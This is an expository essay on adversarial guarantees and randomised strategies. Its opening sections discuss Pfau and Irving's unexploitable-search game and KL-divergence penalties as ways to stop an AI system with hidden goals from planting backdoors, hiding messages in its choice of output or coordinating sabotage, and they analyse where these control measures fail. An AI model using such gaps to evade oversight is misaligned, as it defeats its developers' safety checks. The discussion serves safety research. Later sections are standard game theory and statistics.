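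A system that chooses at random among equally rewarded outputs cannot use the choice to serve a hidden purpose. Developers can encourage randomness by rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. GFlowNets, a family of methods, aim to draw each solution with a probability proportional to its reward, which would prevent a system from hiding a message in its choice of solution. But Pfau and Irving expect this ideal to be computationally infeasible in most cases, and a system that falls short of it can raise its entropy without becoming safer. Suppose a program has twenty variables with two possible names each, plus an optional backdoor. A system that picks the names at random and always includes the backdoor has 20 of the 21 possible bits of entropy. Like total variation, entropy gives renaming a variable the same weight as adding a backdoor.

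They also reject a standard technique from theoretical computer science, accepting only outputs that a random k-bit hash function maps to zero. A random output passes with probability 2^(−k), and raising k until the reward drops shows roughly how many good solutions there are. But no efficient algorithm can find passing outputs when k is large. In a program of several hundred lines, whitespace, comments and variable names can all vary, so k could be in the thousands.

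### The game between Alice and Bob

Pfau and Irving propose a zero-sum game instead. Alice is the AI system that has to do the task, and Bob is its opponent.

1. Bob sees the input and secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that labels every output either evil or not evil.
2. Alice chooses an output without knowing the classifier.
3. If the classifier labels the output not evil, Alice wins.
4. If it labels the output evil, Bob wins if he can produce another output with a similar reward that is not evil by the same rule. Otherwise Alice wins.

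The label "evil" need not have anything to do with harm. Bob may choose any classifier, so Alice has to spread her outputs widely enough to do well against all of them, including any that matches a real hidden goal, even if the designers don't know what that goal is.

Suppose the reward is either 0 or 1, N outputs have a reward of 1, and both players have unlimited computing power. Bob's best strategy is to pick one of the N outputs at random, spare it, and label all the others evil. Alice's best strategy is to choose evenly among the N. She then wins with probability 1/N, exactly like the inspector who has to find the one good lot among N. (Pfau and Irving call Bob's rules singleton classifiers. The single output must be the one he spares. If he labelled only one output evil, he would win with probability 1/N, and he could do better by labelling more.)

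Bob has no other best strategy. Let w(y) be the probability that Alice wins if she plays output y. Every classifier lets at least one output win, because it either accepts some output or labels all of them evil and leaves Bob with nothing to produce. The N values of w(y) therefore add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/N. It equals 1/N only if each classifier Bob uses accepts exactly one output and he accepts all N equally often, so any other strategy gives Alice an output that wins with a probability above 1/N. Pfau and Irving sketch essentially this proof. Alice must also play all N outputs with equal probability, or Bob could accept only her least likely output.

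Alice will hardly ever win when N is large, but this is not a problem. The designers use the game for the behaviour it produces, which is choosing uniformly at random from all the high-reward outputs.

### Good neighbours and one-to-one pairs

When an output is drawn evenly from a set, the chance that it is bad depends on how much of the set is bad. Pfau and Irving start with what they call a weak goal, a probability of one half that the output is bad. To reach it, they rely on the symmetric solutions assumption: "Near every bad output, there is a good output with similar visible ..." For example, a bad output might be a good one with one or more subtle flaws added, and removing the flaws would hardly affect the reward. They conclude from this assumption that at least half of Alice's outputs are good.

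They leave "near" undefined, and say that an analysis with limits on computing power would have to define it. The definition would have to make the good output easy to reach from the bad one, or a Bob with limited computing power might never find it. But no definition of "near" is enough by itself to guarantee 50%, because many bad outputs can be near the same good one.

The following case meets Pfau and Irving's assumption as worded, though they do not discuss it. Suppose a program has k places that can each carry a hidden flaw, and all 2^k versions pass inspection and receive the same reward. Every bad version becomes clean after at most k edits, one for each flaw. Only one version is clean, so all the bad versions have the same good neighbour, and a version drawn uniformly at random is clean with probability 2^(−k). That is one half when k is 1, but 1/1,024 when k is 10.

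Requiring the good output to be a single edit away does not help either. Suppose a program has k places where a flaw can occur, and the inspection catches any program with two or more flaws. Only the clean version and the k versions with one flaw pass. Each of those flawed versions is one edit from the clean one, but the clean version makes up only 1/(k + 1) of the programs that pass, or about 9% when k is 10.

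If every bad output is near a good one, and no good output is near more than D bad ones, there are at most D bad outputs for every good one, so the share of good outputs is at least 1/(D + 1). This share is at least half when D is 1. More generally, a share of at least half requires only that each bad output can be paired with a different good one. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matchings, all these partners can be found nearby exactly when every group of bad outputs has at least as many good neighbours between them as the group has members. This condition holds if only one of the k places can do harm and the others are matters of style. Removing the harmful flaw then pairs each bad version with a different good one, and exactly half of the versions are good.

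Rewordings can also skew the count. Suppose a program has one clean version, and the system can write a backdoored version in a thousand ways. If all versions earn the same reward, an even draw among them has a 1 in 1,001 chance of picking the clean one. If the thousand backdoored versions counted as one, the chance would be one half. The odds therefore depend on which outputs count as different, and a designer needs some measure of closeness to decide that.

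How much a low share of clean outputs matters depends on how the harm from each flaw adds up, as the inspector's guarantee for ten verdicts depended on the scoring. If harm is proportional to the number of flaws, an even draw keeps the expected harm to half the maximum. If an attacker needs only one flaw, the draw hardly protects users.

The same holds for a plan that runs across many outputs. Suppose the system writes twenty such programs, each with ten places. The probability that every program contains at least one flaw is about 98%. But if the plan requires a flaw in one particular place in every program, the probability of getting all twenty is 2^(−20), or less than one in a million. The game is therefore better suited to preventing coordinated sabotage than to preventing flaws in general, which fits its restriction to low-stakes tasks.

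### A smaller set of classifiers

With unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same even draw as the entropy methods. It may have an advantage because designers can restrict Bob's classifiers. Pfau and Irving suggest using short prompts to a language model, with an output counting as evil if Bob's prompt lowers the probability the model gives it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would not need to randomise over names. They estimate that training would converge exponentially faster than with an entropy reward on individual tokens (word fragments) if every safety-relevant property can be described by a prompt whose length grows only logarithmically with the length of the solution.

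The prompts in effect define how close two outputs are. Outputs that no short prompt can tell apart count as the same, however many characters they differ by. The method is therefore safe only if a short prompt can separate every kind of harmful output from the rest. A prompt about unsafe temperatures would work in the label example, but there may be no short prompt for a flaw that takes pages to describe. Bob might also share Alice's hidden goals and avoid the classifiers that would expose them. Pfau and Irving say it is unclear whether the game works well when computation and data are limited.

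### Does the game reward harm?

The commenter who objected to the research example also argued that the game could make a harmless system worse. Suppose the classifiers pick out harmful outputs. If Alice is always harmless, Bob can win by reversing the classifier, so that it labels harmless outputs evil. Alice must then produce harmful outputs some of the time to avoid being predictable. The commenter expected her to be harmful about half the time, and saw no way to reduce that to nearly zero.

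The objection is clearest when Bob has only two classifiers, one that labels all harmful outputs evil and one that labels all harmless outputs evil. If high-reward outputs of both kinds exist, Bob can produce one that his chosen classifier doesn't label evil, so he wins whenever he guesses which kind Alice will choose. This is the game of matching pennies, so Alice's best strategy is to toss a coin. Restricting the classifiers has reduced a large action space to a yes-or-no choice, where the equilibrium is a 50% chance of harm.

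The authors first replied that they expect nearly all outputs to be good under the ideal draw, where each output's probability is proportional to its reward. A system that is always harmless would then already be close to equilibrium, and they thought their emphasis on the symmetric solutions assumption had obscured this. The commenter pointed out that this relies on the ideal draw, which the restricted set of classifiers was meant to replace. The authors agreed that the restricted game is significantly different.

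Their second reply was that only a small fraction of Bob's classifiers would concern safety. Bob would mostly use classifiers about the structure of an answer, such as whether it draws on a particular paper, if Alice were harmless. If she had a hidden goal, he would choose classifiers that rule out most outputs serving that goal, which would make it hard for her to pursue it across tasks. They also expected Bob to prefer narrow classifiers to broad ones such as "anything harmless".

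This second reply is plausible for coordinated sabotage but does not establish that harmful outputs will be rare. The authors distinguish three aims of increasing difficulty: that Alice's outputs cover nearly all reasonable answers, that their flaws do not serve a common goal, and that the total probability of harm is low. They think the first two may be achievable. The third needs many classifiers that spare no harmful outputs. They call this a very strong assumption and doubt that it holds for backdoors in code. They and the commenter largely agree about this third aim, which matters most for high-stakes tasks.

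*Unexploitable search* presents no experiments. When asked how close the method was to restraining a mildly superhuman system, one of its authors described a test that would persuade them. Developers would train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game and see whether the rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal in a reasonable number of steps.

### Staying close to a human

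The commenter preferred to keep the system's behaviour close to that of a person. At any point in a task, a human would take over from the AI system and continue as effectively and safely as possible. A second model would learn to imitate these continuations, and training would penalise the first system for diverging from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the system's distribution P and the imitator's distribution Q:

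KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The penalty is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when the system often does what the imitator would rarely do. Unlike the even draw, it does not depend on good outputs being common among those with a high reward. The commenter argues that actions a human would find highly anomalous are more likely to be harmful, so the penalty directly discourages harm.

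One of the authors first replied that the commenter's proposal has the same weakness as entropy, since it also compares distributions over actions. After reading the proposal more closely, the author withdrew this objection and raised two practical concerns, that the system could not go far beyond human ability and that people would have to supply new demonstrations throughout training. The authors want a method for AI research at a level where sufficiently capable humans may not be available. If access to such people were cheap, the author could imagine preferring the commenter's method, depending on how many demonstrations it needs and how quickly it can correct a system that starts out malign.

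An easier option is to penalise divergence from the base model, the system as it was before this training. The commenter was wary of this because the base model might have hidden goals or be much less capable than a human. The author thought a penalty of either kind would be worth adding to the game, and wanted to see the two compared experimentally.

### Choosing a metric

The labels show how much depends on the choice. Each row gives the distance of two alternatives from "Store below 8 °C".

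| Measure | "Keep below 8 °C" | "Store below 80 °C" |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or not | 1 | 1 |
| Characters edited | 5 | 1 |
| Words replaced | 1 | 1 |
| Difference in maximum temperature (°C) | 0 | 72 |

Edit distance is easy to calculate, and it suits cases where errors come from typing mistakes or where someone wants to know how much work a repair would take. But it doesn't account for meaning, so a designer who limits an agent to small edits of a trusted text rules out most harmless rewordings and still allows an extra zero in a number.

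Measuring the change in a system's parameters instead of its output does not solve this. *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, a review of methods for limiting how far training can change a system, notes that small parameter changes can have arbitrarily large effects on what a model does. Later training methods, such as Trust Region Policy Optimization (2015), therefore limit how much action probabilities change.

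A limit on KL divergence does provide a guarantee when payoffs are bounded. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of KL/2. If the divergence from a trusted strategy is 0.02, the probability of any outcome, however bad, can rise by at most 0.1. Once the divergence reaches 2, the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything, and useful training may require a much larger divergence.

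The divergence also measures how unusual an action is, regardless of how harmful it is. Suppose a human would write a certain dangerous label once in a million times. A system that always writes it has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. A system that always makes six independent wording choices that a human would each make one time in ten has the same divergence. A penalty strict enough to prevent the dangerous label would also prevent the six harmless wording choices. A commenter on *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base* suspected that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence. It keeps the text natural, but a series of natural paragraphs can still lead to a harmful plan.

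If the reward can be wrong by a very large amount, even a tiny divergence may be too much. Suppose the base model produces a certain useless output once in a million times, and that output mistakenly receives a reward of a million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand increases the average reward by about 1,000, with a divergence of only 0.006. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this. When the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough, some strategies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best strategies become arbitrarily useful. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, so they may not have this problem, though later sources of reward could differ.

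The trusted human is also not available at every step, so the penalty has to use a learned imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to the imitator does not guarantee staying close to the human. In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator is unsure what the human would do and gives some probability to actions the human would never take. A system trained to maximise reward will exploit these actions. They propose an imitator that asks the human for help when it is uncertain, which reduces the risk but again requires a human to be available.

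The third option is to measure distance in consequences. If u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, the distance between two actions can be the largest difference the adversary could make between their payoffs:

d(a, b) = maxₛ |u(a, s) − u(b, s)|

A harmless rewording is then at distance zero from the original, and a disastrous one is far away. No subtle failures remain, because two actions that are close under this metric have nearly the same payoff in every state. But calculating the metric requires knowing the payoff of every action in every state, and an agent with that knowledge could screen out the dangerous label directly. The distance also depends on the list of states. If the list includes a far-fetched state in which the word "Keep" leads a nurse to misread the label, the harmless rewording is no longer close to the original.

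In practice, designers have to compare the consequences they can measure, such as the temperature on the label. This works as long as the harm shows up in those measurements. Cohen and colleagues mention systems that choose social media links to get as many clicks as possible. These systems succeeded, but they also affected people in ways their designers never intended. If designers compare only clicks, two selections of links that attract the same number are at distance zero, even if they affect readers differently.

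## Guarantees in continuous and high-dimensional action spaces

Suppose a straight water main, one kilometre long, has a leak somewhere, and a repair crew has time to dig only one hole. The crew's action is a point a between 0 and 1, the state is the position s of the leak, and the metric is the distance along the pipe. If only a hole exactly at the leak counts as a success, the guarantee is 0. A mixed strategy can give positive probability to at most countably many points, but the interval has uncountably many, so the adversary can always put the leak at a point the crew has no chance of choosing.

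Now suppose the crew finds the leak whenever the hole is within r of it. The guarantee is then

v = 1/⌈1/(2r)⌉

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. Garrec (2016), in *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games*, credits this result to a 1983 book by Ruckle and gives a strategy for each side. If r is 0.1, each hole covers 200 metres, and holes at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover the whole pipe. A crew that digs at one of these five points at random finds the leak with probability at least 1/5. The adversary can choose at random among 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These points are more than 0.2 apart, so no hole reaches two of them, and the crew's chance is at most 1/5.

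The guarantee rises in steps because the pipe has ends. Extending the crew's reach from 100 to 124 metres does not raise the guarantee, but at 125 metres four holes cover the pipe and the guarantee becomes 1/4. The ends are also why a crew with a reach of 100 metres should not choose its point uniformly from the whole pipe, since it would then find a leak at either end with a probability of only 0.1. A circular main has no ends, so choosing uniformly is the best strategy there, and the guarantee is 2r for any r up to one half.

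### Covering and packing

The two strategies for the pipe work in any space with a metric. Let N(r) be the covering number at distance r, the fewest actions such that every possible state lies within r of one of them. Let M(r) be the largest number of states that the adversary can place more than 2r apart. Then

1/N(r) ≤ v ≤ 1/M(r)

For the lower bound, the agent draws one of the N(r) covering actions at random. Whatever the state is, at least one of these actions is within r of it, so the agent succeeds with probability at least 1/N(r). For the upper bound, the adversary draws one of the M(r) separated states at random. An action within r of two of them would make them at most 2r apart, by the triangle inequality. Every action is therefore acceptable in at most one of these states and succeeds with probability at most 1/M(r). (In terms of the rule v = 1/τ*, the fractional hitting number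 lies between M(r) and N(r).)

The gap between the bounds is limited when actions and states are points of the same space. Take a set of M(r) points more than 2r apart. Any other point must lie within 2r of one of them, since otherwise it could be added to the set. The points therefore cover the space at distance 2r, so M(r) is at least N(2r). In d dimensions, halving a small distance multiplies the covering number by roughly 2^d, so the bounds can still differ by a factor of about a thousand when d is 10.

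The lower and upper bounds on the guarantee coincide for the pipe but not for a round field. If a searcher's detector reaches 100 metres and the field's radius is also 100 metres, a searcher at the centre finds anything, and the guarantee is 1. If the radius is 101 metres, covering the field takes three positions, and the adversary can choose two points more than 200 metres apart, so the guarantee lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Garrec quotes the exact value from earlier work by Danskin. For a radius of s times the reach, with s between 1 and √2, it is arcsin(1/s)/π, or about 46% here. A searcher at the centre still covers 98% of the area, but the adversary can hide at a random point on the edge, and the searcher reaches less than half of the edge from any position.

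An adversary can also choose a hiding point uniformly at random from the whole space. Any action then succeeds with probability at most the volume of a ball of radius r divided by the volume of the space. Garrec proves that for small r the guarantee is close to this ratio in any closed and bounded region with positive volume, so in d dimensions it shrinks in proportion to r^d.

The rate changes if one action can cover more than a ball. Garrec also studies guards who patrol an area against an attacker who needs a certain amount of time to succeed. In an area of one square kilometre, a guard who stands still and can see 10 metres has about a 0.03% chance of detecting the attacker. A guard with the same range of vision who walks one kilometre during the attack sweeps a strip 20 metres wide and can guarantee about a 2% chance. Halving the range of vision roughly halves the walking guard's chance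 but quarters the standing guard's.

### More dimensions

Suppose an operator has to set d dials, each between 0 and 1, and the machine works only if every dial is within r of its right position. The adversary can choose each position separately, so the guarantees for the single dials multiply:

v = ⌈1/(2r)⌉^(−d)

| Dials | Guarantee for r = 0.1 | Guarantee for r = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
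| 2 | 1/25 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/3,125 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1/9,765,625 | 1/1,024 |

With ten dials and a tolerance of 0.1, the operator can guarantee about a one in ten million chance of success. Even with a tolerance of 0.49, almost half the range of each dial, the guaranteed chance is less than one in a thousand. The adversary can toss a coin for each dial to decide whether the right position is 0 or 1. Any setting is within 0.49 of at most one of the two, so the operator faces the same problem as the inspector who must get ten verdicts right. At a tolerance of 0.5, setting every dial to the middle always works, so the guarantee rises from 1/1,024 to 1.

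The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. If the machine works only when the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the chosen and the right setting is at most 0.1, errors on different dials add up. For ten dials, the ball of acceptable settings then has a volume of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the guarantee is below one in 3.9 billion.

If the operator knows that all ten right positions are equal, the guarantee for a tolerance of 0.1 is again 1/5, just as it was 1/2 for ten lots from a single production run. The set of possible states can also have a fractional dimension. Garrec considers the set left after removing the middle half of [0, 1], then the middle half of each remaining piece, and so on forever. If both players must choose from this set, the guarantee shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of r. For r = 1/256, it is 1/16, compared with 1/128 on the full interval.

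### When near misses earn credit

Suppose now that the machine runs at any setting, not only an acceptable one, but wastes material in proportion to the error |a − s|. With one dial, an operator who sets it to the middle is never more than 1/2 off. No strategy guarantees a smaller expected error, because the adversary can flip a fair coin to set s to 0 or 1, and every setting a then has an expected error of (a + (1 − a))/2 = 1/2.

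An operator who tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1 also has an expected error of 1/2 in every state. The middle setting is better because its error is below 1/2 unless the right position is at one of the ends. Its guarantee also holds against an adversary who sees the action before choosing the state, because the choice isn't random.

With d dials, each running from 0 to 1, the middle setting is within a Euclidean distance of √d/2 of the right one, which is the distance from the centre of a unit cube to a corner. This is about 1.6 for ten dials and 5 for a hundred. No method can guarantee a smaller expected distance, because the adversary can pick the right setting by tossing a fair coin between two opposite corners. These corners are √d apart, so by the triangle inequality the average distance from any setting to the two corners is at least √d/2. If the loss is instead the largest error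 on any single dial, the guarantee stays at 1/2 however many dials there are.

Whether graded losses get worse with dimension therefore depends partly on the units. The worst-case Euclidean error grows with √d, but so does the largest possible error, and choosing the centre always limits the error to half of that maximum. The hit-or-miss guarantee, by contrast, can shrink as the dimension grows. With ten dials, the operator can be sure of an error of at most 0.5 on every dial, but cannot guarantee more than a 1/1,024 chance of being within 0.49 on all of them.

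### Why convex losses make randomising unnecessary

The middle setting does as well as any mixed strategy because the loss is convex. A loss is convex in the action if the loss at the average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses. Let ℓ(a, s) be such a loss, and let ā be the average action under some mixed strategy p. Jensen's inequality then gives, in every state s,

ℓ(ā, s) ≤ Σₐ p(a) · ℓ(a, s)

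An agent can therefore replace any mixed strategy with its average action without doing worse in any state. For squared error, this reduces the expected error by the variance of the randomly chosen action. If the right position is either 0 or 1, a coin toss between them has an expected squared error of 1/2, while choosing the midpoint has a squared error of 1/4.

This argument needs both a convex loss and a convex action space, in which the average of two actions is itself an action. An inspector cannot half accept a batch, and a driver who averages a left turn and a right turn drives off the road. The hit-or-miss loss is not convex, because a point halfway between two strategies that succeed in different states may succeed in neither. A loss that grows with the square root of the error is not convex either, because it rises fastest when the error is small. With this loss, the best single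 setting of one dial has a worst-case loss of about 0.71, but an operator who chooses the middle with probability 0.3 and each end with probability 0.35 keeps the expected loss below 0.64.

Some graded problems require randomising because their actions have no useful average. *Alignment Games* (Lopes Gerum and Lidbetter, 2025) studies where to intervene when both unnecessary action and missed targets count as losses. Suppose pests have infested an unknown stretch of a one-kilometre hedge, and a farmer must choose a stretch to spray. The loss is the length sprayed needlessly plus the infested length left unsprayed. The farmer can guarantee an expected loss of 1/2 by tossing a coin between the left half and the right half. Spraying the middle half, a natural compromise, has a worst-case loss of 3/4, which occurs if only one of the outer quarters is infested. The best fixed choice is the middle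 third, with a worst-case loss of 2/3.

The farmer has infinitely many actions but the same guarantee of one half as the inspector, because each point of the hedge is a separate yes-or-no choice and the loss is the sum of the errors over all points, as when an inspector earns separate credit for each verdict. The two kinds of error can also carry different losses. On a circular hedge, if the loss from missing an infested stretch is three times the loss from spraying a healthy one, Lopes Gerum and Lidbetter find that the farmer should spray three quarters of the circle from a random starting point. The expected loss is 0.75, as it was for the inspector who faced losses of 3 and 1.

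Knowing the extent of the infestation also lowers the loss. If the farmer knows that the pests have infested exactly 100 metres of the straight hedge, but not which 100 metres, it is best to spray nothing, for a loss of 0.1. If they have infested more than half the hedge, it is best to spray all of it.

### How many samples a guarantee requires

Unlike the crew, the operator and the farmer, statisticians usually have some evidence, and can calculate how much of it a given guarantee requires. Suppose an engineer wants to know how a machine's output depends on the settings of its d dials. The engineer tries n random settings, records the output each time with some random noise, and uses the results to estimate the true function f. The action is the estimate g and the state is f, so both are entire functions. The loss is the squared difference between g and f, averaged over all settings.

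If f could be any function at all, samples would reveal nothing about the settings in between, so statisticians assume that it is smooth. For a smoothness β of 1 or less, f may change by at most a constant times the distance between two settings to the power β, and β = 1 is the Lipschitz condition. For larger β, a similar condition applies to the derivatives of f. Stone found the best possible worst-case rate in 1982. In the form given by *Conditional regression for the Nonlinear Single-Variable Model* (2024), the expected squared error is of order

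n^(−2β/(2β + d))

A simple method shows where this comes from when β is 1. It divides the space of settings into cells of side h and estimates f in each cell by the average output of the samples there. The function changes by about h across a cell, which contributes about h² to the squared error. Each cell contains about n·h^d samples, so the noise contributes about 1/(n·h^d). The two are equal when h is n^(−1/(d + 2)), and the squared error is then of order n^(−2/(d + 2)), which is Stone's rate.

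For a squared error of 0.01, each cell needs a side of about 0.1 and about 100 samples. The following figures leave out constants.

| | d = 1 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 10 | 10 billion |
| Samples needed | 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| Factor by which samples must grow to halve the squared error | 2.8 | 64 |

The totals agree with the formula in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), which turns Stone's rate into a sample size proportional to δ^(−(2β + d)/(2β)) for a squared error of δ. The totals are rough because the formula omits constants that depend on the noise and on d, but the growth factors do not depend on these constants. Smoother functions take fewer samples to learn. With β = 2, the same calculation gives about 320 samples for one dial and 10 million for ten.

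The adversary is strong because there are so many cells. In each one it can make the function slightly higher or slightly lower, and the engineer needs about a hundred samples in that cell to tell which. With ten dials, the adversary has ten billion of these yes-or-no choices. The covering number of the set of functions reflects the number of choices. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) gives its logarithm at distance ε as roughly ε^(−d/β), which for β = 1 is the number of cells of side ε.

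No method can improve the rate unless the engineer assumes more about f, as *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) points out. One such assumption is that each dial contributes separately, which makes f a sum of d functions of one variable. According to *Gradient-free stochastic optimization for additive models* (2025), the exponent is then the same as for a single dial.

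The engineer can also start from a predictor known to be close to f. With ten dials and β = 1, a million samples guarantee a squared error of only about 0.1, ignoring constants. A predictor whose squared error is known to be at most 0.01 gives a better guarantee without any samples. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* finds that such a predictor improves the guarantee only if its error is below what the samples alone would achieve. Both assumptions improve the guarantee by limiting which states the adversary can choose. If the dials do interact, or the predictor is worse than the engineer believed, the guarantee no longer holds.

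### When infinite games have no value

A game has a value when the two sides of the minimax equation are equal. They differ in Wald's larger-number game, because a player who knows the opponent's distribution can bring the opponent's chance of winning arbitrarily close to zero. The guaranteed chance of winning is therefore zero for both players, even though one of them wins whenever the numbers differ.

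Several papers have tried to solve the game by allowing more mixed strategies. Under ordinary probability, the chances of drawing 1, 2, 3 and so on must add up to 1. A finitely additive probability only has to add up over finitely many sets at a time, so a player can "draw" from all the natural numbers while giving each of them a probability of zero. If both players do this, the expected payoff depends on whose number one averages over first. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) proves that every expected payoff from −1 to +1 then occurs in some equilibrium, so equilibria exist but do not determine a single value for the game. *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (2011) obtains a value of 0 by requiring the two players' strategies to mirror each other. Neither approach helps an agent who has to name an actual number.

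### Conditions that restore the theorem

Wald's game has no value because there is always a larger number to name. If both players could name infinity, with two infinities counting as a tie, each could avoid losing by naming it, and the game would have a value of 0. A closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, includes both of its endpoints. It is compact, which means roughly that it contains the limits of its sequences and that, for any given distance, a finite number of its points comes within that distance of all the others.

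Ville's result for closed intervals extends to compact action sets in general, so a game on such sets has a value if the payoff is continuous. The proof uses the fact that compact sets have finite covering numbers. For any ε > 0, there is a distance r such that the payoff changes by at most ε when either player moves by at most r. Replacing each set with a finite number of points that cover it at that distance gives a finite game, which has a value by von Neumann's theorem. In the original game, the agent can guarantee at least this value minus ε, and the adversary can hold the agent to at most this value plus ε. The two sides of the minimax equation therefore differ by at most 2ε for every ε > 0, so they are equal.

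The payoff for finding the leak is not continuous, because it drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the hole is more than r away. Garrec therefore uses a weaker condition, from a theorem Sion published in 1958. The searcher's set must be compact, and the payoff must not drop suddenly at a limit. If every hole in a sequence reaches the leak, the point they approach must reach it too. This holds here because a hole exactly r away counts as a success. The game then has a value and the searcher has a best strategy, although the hider may only have strategies that come arbitrarily close to the value.

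Sion's theorem itself relies on convexity. *Two characterizations of quasiconvexity* (2024) sets out its conditions, which for an agent who wants to minimise a loss are as follows:

- The agent's set is convex and compact, and the adversary's set is convex.
- The loss is quasiconvex in the agent's choice: between two choices, it is never higher than at the worse of the two.
- The loss is quasiconcave in the adversary's choice: between two choices, it is never lower than at the lower of the two.
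- The loss does not jump up at a limit of the agent's choices or down at a limit of the adversary's.

Only one of the two sides' sets of options has to be compact. This is useful because, as *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) notes, one side's options are unbounded in many applications.

With the single dial, the error |a − s| is convex in the setting a but not quasiconcave in the right position s. For a = 0.5, the error is 0.5 at s = 0 and s = 1 but zero at s = 0.5. If the adversary had to announce one position, the operator could match it and have no error, so the adversary needs to randomise, though the operator does not. The conditions hold once the adversary may choose a distribution over positions, because the expected error is linear in that distribution.

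For games with payoffs of 0 and 1, Hanneke and colleagues replace distance and convexity with a condition on the pattern of wins and losses. They require a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of states on which the agent's actions can produce every combination of right and wrong. The VC dimension of the leak game is 2, because no hole can reach two leaks and miss one between them. When the VC dimension is finite, a game and all the smaller games made by removing options have values if and only if the original game contains no infinite triangle. An infinite triangle consists of an infinite list of actions and an infinite list of states, where the k-th action succeeds in the first k states and fails in all later ones on the list. The larger-number game has this pattern if ties go to the agent.

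A game that contains such a triangle may still have a value. The leak game is an example. Let the reach be 0.1, and suppose the crew may dig only at 0.1 + 0.05/k and the leak can only be at 0.05/j, for positive whole numbers k and j. The hole reaches the leak exactly when k is at least j, so whoever picks the larger number wins, and this restricted game has no value. If the crew may dig anywhere, it can dig at 0.1, the limit of its restricted positions, and reach all of these leaks, which no restricted position does.

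### Unlimited numbers with a yes-or-no choice

The 50% guarantee can hold even when there are infinitely many states. *Guess the Larger Number* (Gnedin, 2016) analyses a game in which Bob writes two different numbers, of any size, on two cards. Alice turns over one card at random and must say whether its number is the larger. Because she has only two possible answers, she can toss a coin and be right half the time, whatever numbers Bob chose. If she had to name the hidden number instead, she would have no guaranteed chance of being right.

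Surprisingly, she can do better than the coin against every pair of numbers. She draws a threshold t from a distribution that covers the whole number line, such as the normal distribution, and says "larger" if the number she sees is at least t. If both of Bob's numbers are on the same side of t, she is right with probability 1/2. If t falls between them, she is certain to be right. For numbers a < b, her chance is

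1/2 + ½ · P(a < t ≤ b)

which is always above one half.

The guarantee is nevertheless exactly 1/2, because Bob can make Alice's advantage as small as he likes. Suppose he must use whole numbers from 1 to m + 1. His best strategy is to pick one of the m pairs of neighbours at random. Alice then learns nothing from the number she sees unless it is 1 or m + 1, and her guarantee is 1/2 + 1/(2m). This is 55% for numbers up to 11 and 50.5% for numbers up to 101. Without an upper limit, Bob can bring her chance as close to 50% as he likes but never exactly to 50%, so he has no best strategy, although the game has a value.

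Writing numbers close together does not protect Bob on its own. In Gnedin's example, Bob always writes a multiple of three and the next number up, so Alice can win every time by checking whether the number she sees is divisible by three. Numbers far apart can serve Bob just as well as close ones, provided that seeing one rarely reveals whether the other is larger.

Alice's advantage over the coin comes from the random choice of card. If Bob could decide which card she sees, he could always show her a 0 and write 1 or −1 on the other card with equal probability, so her chance of winning would be exactly 50%. More shuffled cards help her. Suppose Bob writes three different numbers, and Alice sees two of them before guessing whether the second is larger than the third. She can use the first number as her threshold. All six orders are equally likely, so the threshold falls between the other two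 numbers in a third of cases, and she wins with probability 2/3 whatever Bob writes.

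## Repeated decisions against an adversary

The guarantees so far concern a single decision, but many agents make the same choice repeatedly and can see how earlier rounds went. For example, a buyer might order from one of n suppliers every day. The payoff uₜ(a) of supplier a on day t lies between 0 and 1. Each day, the adversary sets all n payoffs. It knows the buyer's method and every past order, but not which supplier the buyer is about to draw.

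Experience does not raise the guarantee by itself. If exactly one supplier is good each day, the adversary can pick a new one at random every time, and the buyer's chance stays at 1/n however far back the records go. If the adversary may also make every delivery bad, the buyer can guarantee nothing. Researchers therefore compare the agent with a benchmark that the adversary can harm too. Regret is the gap, over T rounds, between the agent's total payoff and that of the best fixed action in hindsight:

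R = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a) · uₜ(a)

where pₜ is the agent's mixed strategy in round t. The benchmark has to be a fixed action. Against an adversary who draws the good supplier at random, a buyer compared with the best choice of each separate day would fall behind by 1 − 1/n a day, whatever the method.

### Low regret with poor results

If every available action fails, an agent has no regret, because no fixed action would have done better. In a less extreme case, an agent must name one of 1,000 labels in each of a million rounds, and the adversary draws the right label at random. Any method, including naming the same label every time, is right about 1,000 times, an accuracy of 0.1%. Always naming the label that happened to be drawn most often would have been right about 1,100 times, so the regret is about 100, or 0.0001 per round. With more rounds, the regret per round tends to zero while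 the accuracy stays at 0.1%.

Regret also leaves out how the adversary would have reacted to different behaviour. For example, an agent might have a neighbour who helps today only if the agent helped yesterday. Each gets 0.6 when both help and 0.2 when neither does, and someone who helps alone gets 0. An agent that never helps soon gets 0.2 a day. Its regret is close to zero, because it would have got nothing by helping a neighbour who wasn't helping, yet an agent that always helped would have got three times as much. For this reason, Kosoy (2024) calls low regret a relatively "modest" goal in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*.

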